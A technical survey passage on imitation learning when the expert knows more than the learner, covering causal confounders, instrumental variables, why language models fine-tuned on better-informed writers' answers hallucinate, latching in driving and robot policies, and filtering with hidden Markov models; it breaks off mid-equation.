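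The number of bits is a poor guide to how much reward the learner loses. An expert might walk around a pillar on the left or the right, depending on a hidden whim. That is also one bit, but a copy that picks a side at random does just as well as the expert. A copy trained with squared error on steering angles would fit the mean angle and hit the pillar. When the remaining loss is zero, the learner can reproduce the expert exactly. *RAIL* (2026) gives as a sufficient condition that the expert's extra information makes no difference to the action once the learner's observation is known.

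An expert's success rate is also a poor guide to how much a learner can gain from it. *PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case. The task is to write a string of $T$ bits that are all equal. The learner starts by flipping a fair coin for each bit and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 attempts for ten bits. The expert sees the last bit of the learner's finished string and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But at each position, the last bit is independent of everything the learner has written so far. The expert's advice therefore averages out to a fair coin flip, which is what the learner already does, so training changes nothing. The learner could have solved the task without hidden information by repeating its first bit.

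### PoisonedDoors

In PoisonedDoors, a task designed by Weihs and colleagues, the learner needs only to take a safe option that the expert ignores, whereas in the two-door problem it has to gather information. There are $N \geq 3$ doors. The first is locked, and entering the right code always gives a reward of 1, while a wrong code gives 0. The code never changes, but the learner doesn't know it at the start. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2.

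An expert who knows the good door opens it and earns 2. A learner without that knowledge does best to enter the code and earn 1. The copy ignores the locked door and picks evenly among the other $N-1$, for an expected reward of

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

This is 0 with three doors and −0.67 with four, and it approaches −2 as the number of doors grows.

A common remedy is to continue with reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on actual rewards. Here that can be worse than starting from scratch. Reinforcement learning can improve only on actions that the policy tries, and a good copy almost never tries the locked door, while an untrained policy sometimes does. The copy first has to unlearn its preference for the other doors, then find the code by chance, and a nearly correct code earns no reward.

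Weihs and colleagues ran this task with four doors and a code of ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 59,049 possible codes. Reinforcement learning alone, using the standard algorithm PPO, ended at 0. The table shows how imitation did, depending on who acted while the expert supplied the labels. Each number is the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings.

| Who acts during imitation | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO |
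|---|---|---|
| The learner | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| The expert at first, then gradually the learner (DAgger) | −0.59 | −0.45 |
| The expert | −0.62 | −0.50 |

Imitation alone came close to the predicted reward of −0.67. Letting the learner act made no real difference, because the expert's labels still depend on the same hidden information. Further training with PPO recovered some of the lost reward but never reached the 0 that a learner with no expert earned. ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, decides at each step whether to imitate or to use rewards, and it reached the safe policy's reward of 1. When it started from a copy of the expert, however, it ended at about −0.1.

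Starting from a copy of the expert can help. In a maze with rivers of lava, the expert follows the shortest path, and the learner can mostly work out the expert's moves from the surroundings it sees. PPO alone scored 0 out of 1, imitation scored 0.88, and imitation followed by PPO scored 0.94. When Weihs and colleagues darkened the maze and added a light switch, which the expert doesn't need, both imitation methods fell to about 0.

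Small differences in information can matter too. In another of their tasks, a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the learner sees only nearby squares. The copy wanders at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away and the learner sees one square in each direction, the copy needs 91 steps on average, compared with 19 for a learner that walks straight to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there. In a two-dimensional version, learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, but much worse when it saw only slightly farther. The largest differences were not always the most harmful.

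### The hidden variable as a confounder

In causal inference, the prize's location is called an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause of the expert's action and the reward. Recordings show how often the expert takes each action in each visible situation. A deployed learner can match those frequencies, but its actions are not linked to the prize's location, so its rewards may differ from the expert's.

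Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the difference with drone recordings of highway traffic. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate. In their simplified model, the driver always makes the right choice and gets a reward of 1, but for any given position, accelerating is right exactly half the time. A clone that accelerates as often as the driver does at each position gets an average reward of 0.5.

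They call an expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards in every world consistent with a given causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. The simplest sufficient condition is that the learner sees everything that influences the expert's action. Behavior cloning is then valid. The general condition is weaker:

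- Delete the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining association between action and reward comes from common causes.
- Look for a set of variables that the learner sees before acting and that makes the action and the reward independent in this reduced diagram.
- If such a set exists, a clone that uses only those variables matches the expert's performance. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee a match.

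This explains why the hidden whim at the pillar is harmless. It influences the action but not the reward, so there is nothing to block. Likewise, if the tail light affected only the driver's habits and not the quality of the driving, the clone would match the driver's performance without predicting each action. At the two doors, no visible variable blocks the influence of the prize's location, so the learner cannot match the expert's 10.

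The condition concerns whether imitation is guaranteed to work in every world that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone does not. Failing the condition also doesn't rule out what the learner could achieve by other means, such as listening for the prize or entering the code.

A learner can sometimes match an expert who has an additional sense. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a human driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that cannot hear them. In their model, the learner can match the driver because it can work out when a horn sounds by combining views from cameras facing forward, backward and sideways. Without the side camera, no policy scores above 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

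Copying several decisions in a row is harder, because a learner can copy each one as well as possible and still fail. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, the expert's first action equals a hidden bit $U_1$. A visible cue then shows whether $U_1$ differs from another hidden bit, $U_2$, and the expert's next action repeats the cue. The reward is 1 if there is an even number of ones among the two actions and $U_2$. This always holds for the expert, because each hidden bit enters the count twice and cancels. The learner can copy the response to the cue perfectly, but its first action is unrelated to $U_1$, so $U_1$ does not cancel and the average reward is 0.5. This case passes an older step-by-step criterion but fails theirs, which checks each action on the assumption that the learner, not the expert, takes all the later ones. The same check can also show that a later action makes an earlier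 mistake irrelevant.

### What instrumental variables can remove

Some confounders are hidden from the expert as well. A gust of wind can push a drone off course and also disturb the pilot's steering for a few seconds. The recordings then contain a correlation between position and steering that the pilot never intended, and a policy cloned from them learns it as if it were part of the pilot's skill.

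Economists handle such cases with an instrumental variable: something that influences the input, has no other route to the output, and is independent of the hidden disturbance. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use old history as the instrument. In their model the recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

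where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, the expert sees $u^o_t$, and nobody sees the noise $u^\varepsilon_t$. One of their examples is airline pricing. Experts set profit margins with knowledge of seasonal demand that the data lacks, while fluctuating costs shift the final prices. Cloning from the history $h_t$ absorbs part of the noise, because earlier noise has left traces in that history. If noise $k$ steps apart is independent, the older history $h_{t-k}$ says nothing about the present noise, and the learner's policy $\pi_h$ has to satisfy

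$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

This requires noise that adds to the action, a known upper limit on how long the noise lasts, and old history that still helps to predict the present. The longer the noise lasts, the older the history used as an instrument must be, and the weaker the instrument becomes.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, address how to choose $k$. An earlier method always used the previous state, and its performance dropped sharply when they let each disturbance affect three actions in a row instead of two. Their own method tests past states one at a time and accepts a state as an instrument if it is independent of the part of the action that the fitted policy doesn't explain. If all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed, the test accepts invalid instruments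 as well as valid ones.

Neither method gives the learner the expert's private knowledge. Zeng and colleagues assume that the expert acts on a state the learner also sees. Shao and colleagues aim for the average of $\pi_E$ given the history, so they remove the distortion caused by the noise but keep the averaging. If there were no sounds at the two doors, their learner would still choose left or right with equal probability.

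### Answers from writers who know more than the model

Something similar happens when developers fine-tune a language model on answers by human writers, who may know facts that the model does not. Suppose a writer correctly answers a question about an obscure scientist's date of birth. A model that never learned the date cannot derive it from the question, but it can learn to answer such questions with a specific date in a confident tone. The writer had no reason to express doubt, so doubt is rare in these demonstrations, just as listening is rare in those of the expert at the two doors. When asked about another obscure person, a model that imitates the writers' average behavior makes a plausible guess.

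The analogy is imperfect, because a model can memorize the training answers and acquire some of what the writers knew. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that learning the new ones increases errors about facts the model already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that errors increase with the share of new facts, and that answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the training answers to questions the model could not have answered. The averaging account predicts this resemblance.

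Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the remedy this suggests by removing facts the model hadn't already learned from the training answers. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without fine-tuning, and 3,468 conversations by volunteers. For each factual claim in an answer, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim stayed if at least two questions got a matching answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge failed this test. The other model then rewrote the answers without them, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

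They tested the fine-tuned models on 500 varied topics and on biographies of 500 people, checking each claim against web pages or Wikipedia. The table also includes a simpler filter that drops claims the base model assigns a low probability.

| | Standard answers | Low-probability claims removed | Unrecalled claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics: share of claims with support | 76.6% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
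| Topics: claims with support | 8,059 | 8,111 | 6,157 |
| Topics: refusals | 2 | 0 | 55 |
| Biographies: share of claims with support | 36.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: claims with support | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 3 | 252 |

The stricter filter makes the model more reliable but less informative. On biographies, it halves the supported claims but cuts unsupported ones much further, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Nearly all the refusals concern subjects on which the standard model made things up, although the filtered model also refuses some questions about well-known topics. The simpler filter improves accuracy with almost no loss of correct claims, so filtering can reduce some of the guessing without adding refusals. Replacing the writers' answers with the base model's own text did not help (73.0% and 34.0%). Becker and colleagues point out that such text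 contains the model's errors, which training can reinforce.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a rival explanation for some of these errors, attributing them mainly to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece caused no such mistakes, even alongside many other new facts. A general habit of guessing would not depend on whether a name sounds like a city. But the two accounts can both be true, because the interference account concerns facts the model once knew and then lost, while the averaging account concerns questions it could never answer. The results on biographies bear mostly on the averaging account, since many of those people are obscure.

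### Predicting pairs of expert answers

Removing unknown claims requires a separate estimate of what information the model has. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to provide that estimate itself. They collect two independent expert answers to each question and train the model to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. The first answer helps the model predict the second only when the experts have information the model lacks, because it reveals part of that information.

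Let $p_1(y)$ be the model's probability for an answer $y$, and $p_2(y \mid y)$ its probability for $y$ after it has seen an expert give the same answer. The model's confidence in $y$ is

$$C(y) = \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y \mid y)}.$$

At the two doors, $p_1(\text{left}) = 0.5$. Once one expert has opened the left door, a second expert in the same episode will certainly do the same, so $p_2 = 1$ and $C = 0.5$. If the experts are replaced by people who know nothing and flip coins, the model's first prediction is still 0.5, but one person's choice no longer helps to predict another's, so $C = 1$. An ordinary clone behaves identically in both cases, but pairs of choices from the same episode can be used to tell whether the variation comes from missing information or from the experts' own randomness.

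Confidence also limits how often the model gives an answer that no expert would give. Let $P$ be the true probability that an expert answers $y$, which varies across cases the model cannot tell apart. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for pairs match the actual frequencies, then $p_1(y) = \mathbb{E}[P]$ and $p_1(y)\,p_2(y \mid y) = \mathbb{E}[P^2]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[P]^2 \leq \mathbb{E}[P^2]\,\Pr(P > 0)$, and therefore

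$$\Pr(P = 0) \leq 1 - C(y).$$

A model that answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95 will give an impossible answer at most 5% of the time. Pairs of answers also help measure the loss described at the start of this section. The average of $\log\big(p_2(y_2 \mid y_1)/p_1(y_2)\big)$ over real pairs is the mutual information between the two answers, which cannot exceed $I(A;R \mid Z)$. In the two-door example, both quantities equal one bit.

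Johnson and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answers questions about the digits of π with varied true statements, such as "that's an even number". The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and it gave the guess "Sure, that's six" a confidence of 0.25. Across the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements usually stayed below the bound. Filtering by confidence kept more answers with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated answers. Calibration was imperfect, and confidence occasionally exceeded 1, sometimes by a factor of thousands when the first answer was garbled. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

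They also trained a model on routes around or across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model's input showed it half the time. When the patch was hidden, the confidence filter rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it. An ordinary clone would have crossed at random.

This works because the experts sometimes walked around the lake. In the two-door example, the filter would reject opening either door, and the learner would have no action to copy because no expert ever listened. The two answers in a pair must also come from experts who have the same hidden information, and few existing datasets contain such pairs. The filter also assigns full confidence to any mistake that all the experts make.

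## Giving the learner a memory without teaching it to repeat itself

A learner that can't see what the expert sees may still be able to infer it as an episode goes on. For example, a camera image doesn't show how slippery a floor is, but a few steps across it do. Training the learner on its history instead of only its latest observation gives it access to this kind of evidence, but with behavior cloning it often makes the learner worse. The past actions in the recordings are the expert's, so they reveal some of what the expert knew. After deployment, the learner still treats past actions as evidence of what the expert knew, even though it chose them itself without that knowledge.

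### Reports from driving

LeCun, Muller and colleagues gave an early warning in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. They trained a 50-centimeter truck to steer from a single pair of camera images. They deliberately left out earlier images because they expected a network that saw them to keep the truck turning at its current rate, so that it would drive in circles. People steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn, which successive images reveal, predicts the next steering angle very well.

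Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe the same problem in *ChauffeurNet*, their work at Waymo, a self-driving company. In recordings of human drivers, a car slows down before it stops at a stop sign. A network that sees the car's past motion can learn to use this slowing as its cue to stop. When the network drives, nothing makes the car start slowing, so it never stops.

A car's speed alone is enough to make the learner repeat itself, since it summarizes the driver's recent actions in one number. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that their simulated cars often stopped and failed to start again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still for the next moment. They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of episodes that failed this way rose with the amount of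 data.

Tests on recorded data don't reveal the problem. Bagnell's lecture describes a program for changing lanes that agreed with human drivers 99% of the time. It had learned to repeat its previous decision, so it never abandoned a lane change once it had started.

A learner latches when it repeats its own past action because it treats that action as evidence of what the expert knew. Latching is one form of what de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call causal confusion, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Giving a clone more information can therefore make it perform worse.

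### A bandit with a hidden context

The two-door problem can't show latching, because opening a door ends the episode. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a "bandit" with five arms, which the learner can pull repeatedly. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of this bandit in detail.

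Both are examples of a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode starts with a context $c$ drawn from a distribution $p(c)$, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a, c)$ and the reward $r(s, a, c)$ may both depend on $c$. Only the expert sees the context, so the learner faces a POMDP in which $c$ is the hidden state.

In the bandit, the context is the number of the correct arm, and all five are equally likely. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability $1 - \epsilon_{\text{exp}}$ and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the arm was correct, but it is wrong with probability $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. A correct pull earns a reward of 1, which the learner doesn't see. The problem looks easy because a wrong pull wastes only one step and every pull gives some information.

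### Two posteriors over the context

A clone learns to predict the expert's next action from the history. To do this as well as possible, it must weight each context by how well that context explains the recording, including the expert's choices:

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid s_i, c)\; T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

This is correct while the expert is acting. When the learner acts, the probability of its action is $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$, which is the same for every context and cancels when the weights are normalized. What remains is

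$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

This second posterior is the learner's belief. In causal inference terms, it treats past actions as interventions. The learner chose them without knowing the context, so they provide evidence about the context only through their effects. With either posterior, the learner then averages the expert's policy over contexts, choosing $a$ with probability $\sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\, \pi^E(a \mid s_t, c)$.

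Suppose the expert's error rate is 0.1 and the signal's is 0.2. The learner starts with no information and pulls arm 1 at random, and the signal indicates that this choice was wrong.

| | Arm 1 | Each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, counting the pull as the expert's | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 |
| Posterior | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Weight, counting the pull as an intervention | 0.2 | 0.8 |
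| Posterior | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The clone now treats arm 1, which was just reported wrong, as probably correct and pulls it again with probability 0.63, compared with 0.08 for the other learner. If it does and the signal again reports an error, the probability it assigns to arm 1 being correct rises to 0.95. Because an expert would rarely pull a wrong arm, each pull multiplies the clone's odds on arm 1 against any other arm by 36, while each error report only divides them by 4.

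Better signals can reverse this. When a learner keeps pulling a wrong arm, each pull adds $\ln 36 = 3.58$ to the logarithm of those odds, and the signals subtract on average

$$(1 - 2\epsilon_{\text{obs}}) \ln \frac{1 - \epsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

This is 0.83 when the signal's error rate is 20%, so the clone stays where it is, and 4.50 when the error rate is 1%, so the clone eventually leaves. The behavior switches at an error rate between 2% and 3%, where a small change determines whether the clone recovers from a wrong start.

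### What happens in the bandit

Ortega and colleagues show sample runs of twenty pulls, in which the expert is right 60% of the time and the signal 75% of the time. The three learners that treated their own actions as if the expert had chosen them settled on three different arms, only one of which was correct. The three that treated their actions as interventions tried several arms and then pulled the right one increasingly often.

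Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates and checked whether the learner had made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 pulls, averaging over 100 trials per setting. The learner using the second posterior matched the expert at every setting except a signal error rate of exactly 0.5, where the signal carries no information. The clone succeeded in some regions and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. In one setting where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, which is right one time in five.

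In runs printed in Bagnell's lecture, clones of careless experts did better than clones of careful ones. The signal was wrong 5% of the time. A clone of an expert who erred 1% of the time kept pulling a wrong arm for nearly all of 100 pulls, while a clone of an expert who erred 20% of the time soon found the right one. A careless expert's pull is weaker evidence of which arm is right, so the signals can outweigh it.

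These learners compute the posteriors exactly instead of training a network, so the failure isn't caused by limited data or a weak model. Ortega and colleagues stress that the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how many demonstrations it has. The bias shrinks only if the observations reveal the context so clearly that the actions add little information about it.

### Collecting labels on the learner's own histories

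To learn the second posterior, a network must train on histories in which it chose the actions. DAgger provides these if the learner takes the history as input. The learner acts without seeing the context, and each history is labeled with the action chosen by an expert who sees the context. Each history then occurs with the different contexts in the proportions given by the learner's belief, here $p_{\text{on}}$, as with the clairvoyant oracle described earlier. The expert's labels therefore average out to the right policy without anyone having to compute a posterior.

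An older procedure called Forward trains a separate policy for each time step. It trains the first policy, runs it to produce histories for the second, and so on, so each policy learns from the histories it will face. The drawback is that it needs as many policies as there are steps. Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", in which the learner predicts the expert's action and draws its own from that prediction. Training then penalizes the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to Forward with this penalty as its loss.

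All three need an expert who can answer in situations the learner has created. This is easy when the expert is a program. *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026) describes a simulation of hotel pricing in which the teacher sees a competitor's past prices and labels the histories of a student that sees only its own hotel's past prices. A human driver would find this much harder, because they would have to name the right steering angle while the car does something else.

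A simulator can replace the expert's answers. In reward matching, the learner acts in the simulator, and training adjusts its policy until a second program can no longer find a reward function that scores the expert's recorded runs above the learner's. The learner again trains on the consequences of its own actions.

Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the learner picks a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues explain that switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different context. Even a dataset that contains every possible sequence has this problem. They conclude that a solution needs assumptions about the hidden variable, but leave open how to build these into training.

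### Tests with simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot earns rewards for running at a target speed drawn at random for each episode. The expert sees the target. HalfCheetah's learner sees only whether it is running faster or slower than the target, while Ant's learner gets no information about the target for 200 steps and then sees it. The experts' average returns were 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant.

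Each method produced two learners, one given only the latest state and the other given the last five states and four actions. With cloning, the history lowered the average return on both robots. With DAgger, it caused no sharp decline, and the learner with history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than the one without.

Both methods started from 25 demonstrations and used about the same amount of computation, but DAgger then added nine rounds of newly labeled runs, so some of its advantage could come from having more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) controls for the number of labels in a task where a robot retrieves objects from a pile. With 26,373 labels each, a learner trained on the expert's situations succeeded in 66.7% of scenes, and one trained on situations that a learner had reached succeeded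 in 87.8%. Raising the expert data to 111,555 labels brought the first learner only to 78.8%, so the source of the labels mattered more than their number in that task.

### When the learner catches up with the expert

The learner will make mistakes early in an episode, before it can know the context. The most one can hope for is that these mistakes stop mattering as the episode gets longer. Let $J$ be the expected total reward over $T$ steps and $\varepsilon_t$ the probability that the learner's action at step $t$ of its own run differs from the expert's. For an expert that always picks the same action in a given state and context, the proof in Bagnell's lecture comes down to one line:

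$$\frac{J(\pi^E) - J(\pi)}{T} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[ Q^E(s_t, c, \pi^E(s_t, c)) - Q^E(s_t, c, \pi(h_t)) \big] \le \frac{H}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $Q^E$ is the value of an action if the expert takes over afterwards, and $H$ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the value under that assumption. If $\varepsilon_t$ goes to zero and $H$ stays bounded, the average gap also goes to zero.

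The theorem of Swamy and colleagues states the requirements more generally:

- **Identifiability.** The history must eventually reveal as much about the context as is needed to judge the actions.
- **Asymptotic realizability.** In addition, some policy available to the learner must come to match the expert as the history grows.
- **Recoverability.** The expert must be able to recover from any mistake at a limited cost, which is the role of $H$. In the bandit, a wrong pull costs one reward.

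Under these conditions, on-policy imitation eventually earns as much per step as the expert. For cloning, the paper can bound the gap only by the sum of all cloning's errors, including the early ones. Cloning measures its errors on the expert's histories, which can differ greatly from the learner's. In the worked example, the first signal indicates a wrong arm in 26% of the expert's episodes but in 68% of the learner's.

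They use a path along a cliff to show that the weaker bound can be tight. At step $t$ the learner steps off with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error rate goes to zero, but the chance that it is still on the path after $t$ steps is also $1/(t+1)$, so it almost certainly falls. This example has no hidden context, and it shows why recoverability matters, since an expert's corrections can't undo a fall. The two-door problem violates the conditions too, since opening the wrong door is irreversible and the expert never recommends listening.

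History doesn't help the learner when the hidden variable is redrawn at every step. Suppose chance picks a new correct arm before each pull. Past signals then carry no information about the current arm, so the belief returns to one in five each time and $\varepsilon_t$ never falls. An expert with an error rate of 0.1 earns 0.9 per pull, while the learner earns 0.2 whether it uses cloning or DAgger. The clone doesn't latch, because the expert's successive pulls are also unrelated. This problem arises in practice when a driver reacts to a brief signal that the learner's sensors miss.

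### Fixes that use only recordings

Developers often can't query an expert, so many have tried to use recordings alone to keep the learner from repeating itself. The simplest approach is still to withhold the history. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes single-image input as the preferred solution in leading imitation methods for driving, although a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving.

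A milder version hides the past some of the time. Bansal and colleagues removed the car's past motion from half of their training examples, so the network had to find other reasons for the driver's behavior. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed as an input but also trained the network to predict it from the image, which encourages the network to attend to visible causes such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in normal traffic, and some cars still stopped and never restarted. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes other methods that give more weight to moments when the expert's action changes, or that feed the prediction of a single-image model into a model that sees several images.

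Swamy and colleagues object that such methods are hard to guarantee, because only interaction with the environment can rule out compounding errors. The objection is strongest when the expert has information the learner lacks. But often the learner can see everything it needs, and the last action is just an easier clue. Then the right policy fits the recordings as well as the wrong one does, and a better training method may find it. Even so, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each known case has needed its own fix, and that no one has shown that any of these fixes works in another case.

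### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most models that turn images and instructions into robot actions use only the current observation, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because models come to rely on misleading cues in them.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to fly a drone through simulated forests by cloning a planner that knew the map, using about 5.5 million frames. The network's median error was 0.02 meters per second on the planner's own flights, but it failed all 60 test missions. To find out why, Lee swapped single inputs between frames. Swapping the last command changed the output by 0.85 meters per second, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead.

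DAgger did not solve the problem either. The first round raised the success rate to 21.1%, but a second reached only 12.8%, and four more attempts, including hiding inputs at random and weighting the moments of change, reached at most 15.6%. Each recipe had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little. The theorem assumes that the learner can eventually match the expert. This learner may have lacked the information to do so, since in 26% to 36% of its decisions it flew in a direction where its camera had no valid view. A separate safety program that remembered obstacles for 15 seconds and could override the learner raised the first DAgger policy's success rate to 52.2%.

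*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory for robot arms on tasks that require one, such as searching drawers without reopening them. In the paper's own method, shown in the last column, a vision-language model picks out a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and the policy receives only those moments and the present one.

| Task | Current images | Plain history | History, plus prediction of past actions | Key moments |
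|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Rebuild a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Giving the robot plain history worked no better on average than giving it none, and the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty. Mark and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations covering only a small share of possible histories. In a simulated task of entering a password, they also trained the network to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which is exactly what it needed to remember. This improved the predictions on expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

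Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about plain history. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that one common network design failed badly with long histories, while another did well on many tasks with a normal amount of data. Long-history policies that moved the object successfully usually remembered where to return it, so the main problem was handling, not memory. When data was scarce, training on a mixture of short and long histories raised the success rate by a factor of 1.25 to 2 on most tasks. Mark and colleagues likewise found that plain history caught up with key moments on the mug task given enough demonstrations.

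These results are consistent with the distinction between the two posteriors. The demonstrator has no private information in such tasks, since both it and the learner could see where a block started. The observations alone determine the context, so the two posteriors agree and, unlike in the bandit, more data can teach the learner to use history correctly.

A useful history can also turn harmful within one episode. *MOON* (2026) reports paired tests on four robot navigation policies, each restarted from the same point with and without its visual history. On the correct route, clearing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. Just after the robot had strayed, clearing it raised the rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. When the robot had strayed and had just moved forward, an expert would keep going straight in 2% of cases, while the policies did so in 48% with their history and 11% without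 it. A history from another building did almost as much harm as the robot's own, so the policies seem to have responded more to the history's presence and length than to its content. A program that clears the history when it detects that the robot is lost, combined with a policy trained for recovery, raised overall success by 5 to 6 points on two benchmarks. Clearing the history at random moments led to lower success than leaving it alone.

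The same kind of test can show that a memory works properly. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), a robot has to repeat an action a given number of times. Masking a past repetition in its video history changed the count it acted on, while masking a stretch where nothing relevant happened did not.

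## Estimating the hidden state with a hidden Markov model

A network trained on histories has to learn how the past relates to the hidden state. A developer can instead include the hidden state in a model, estimate the model's probabilities from recordings, and have the learner compute its belief with Bayes' rule. This requires more assumptions, but it separates the evidence in the observations from the evidence in the expert's actions, whereas a trained network blends the two.

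### Filtering when the prize moves

Suppose again that the prize at the two doors switches sides with probability 0.1 between sounds. If $b$ is the learner's belief that the prize is on the left, and $p$ allows for a possible move, a sound from the left gives

$$p = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b), \qquad b' = \frac{0.85\,p}{0.85\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)}.$$

| Agreeing sounds | Belief, fixed prize | Belief, moving prize | Reward for opening, fixed | Reward for opening, moving |
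|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.953 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.973 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.977 | 10 | 7.4 |

Setting $b' = b$ gives $0.56b^2 - 0.46b - 0.085 = 0$, whose positive root, 0.977, is the ceiling. The risk of opening the wrong door never falls below 2.3%, however many sounds agree, because the prize may have just moved.

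A learner that wrongly assumes the prize never moves becomes overconfident and slow to revise its belief. After five sounds from the left, it assigns a probability of 0.9998 to the prize being behind the left door. It then needs six sounds from the right before it favors the door on the right, whereas a learner with the correct model needs only two.

### Fitting the model to recordings

The learner now needs the probabilities themselves. The developer chooses a number of hidden states and starting guesses for three things: the initial distribution $\mu(s)$, the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s)$ and the observation probabilities $O(o \mid s)$. For a recording $o_1, \dots, o_n$, a forward pass and a backward pass then compute

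$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_1(s) &= \mu(s)\,O(o_1 \mid s), & \alpha_{t+1}(s') &= O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s)\,\alpha_t(s), \\
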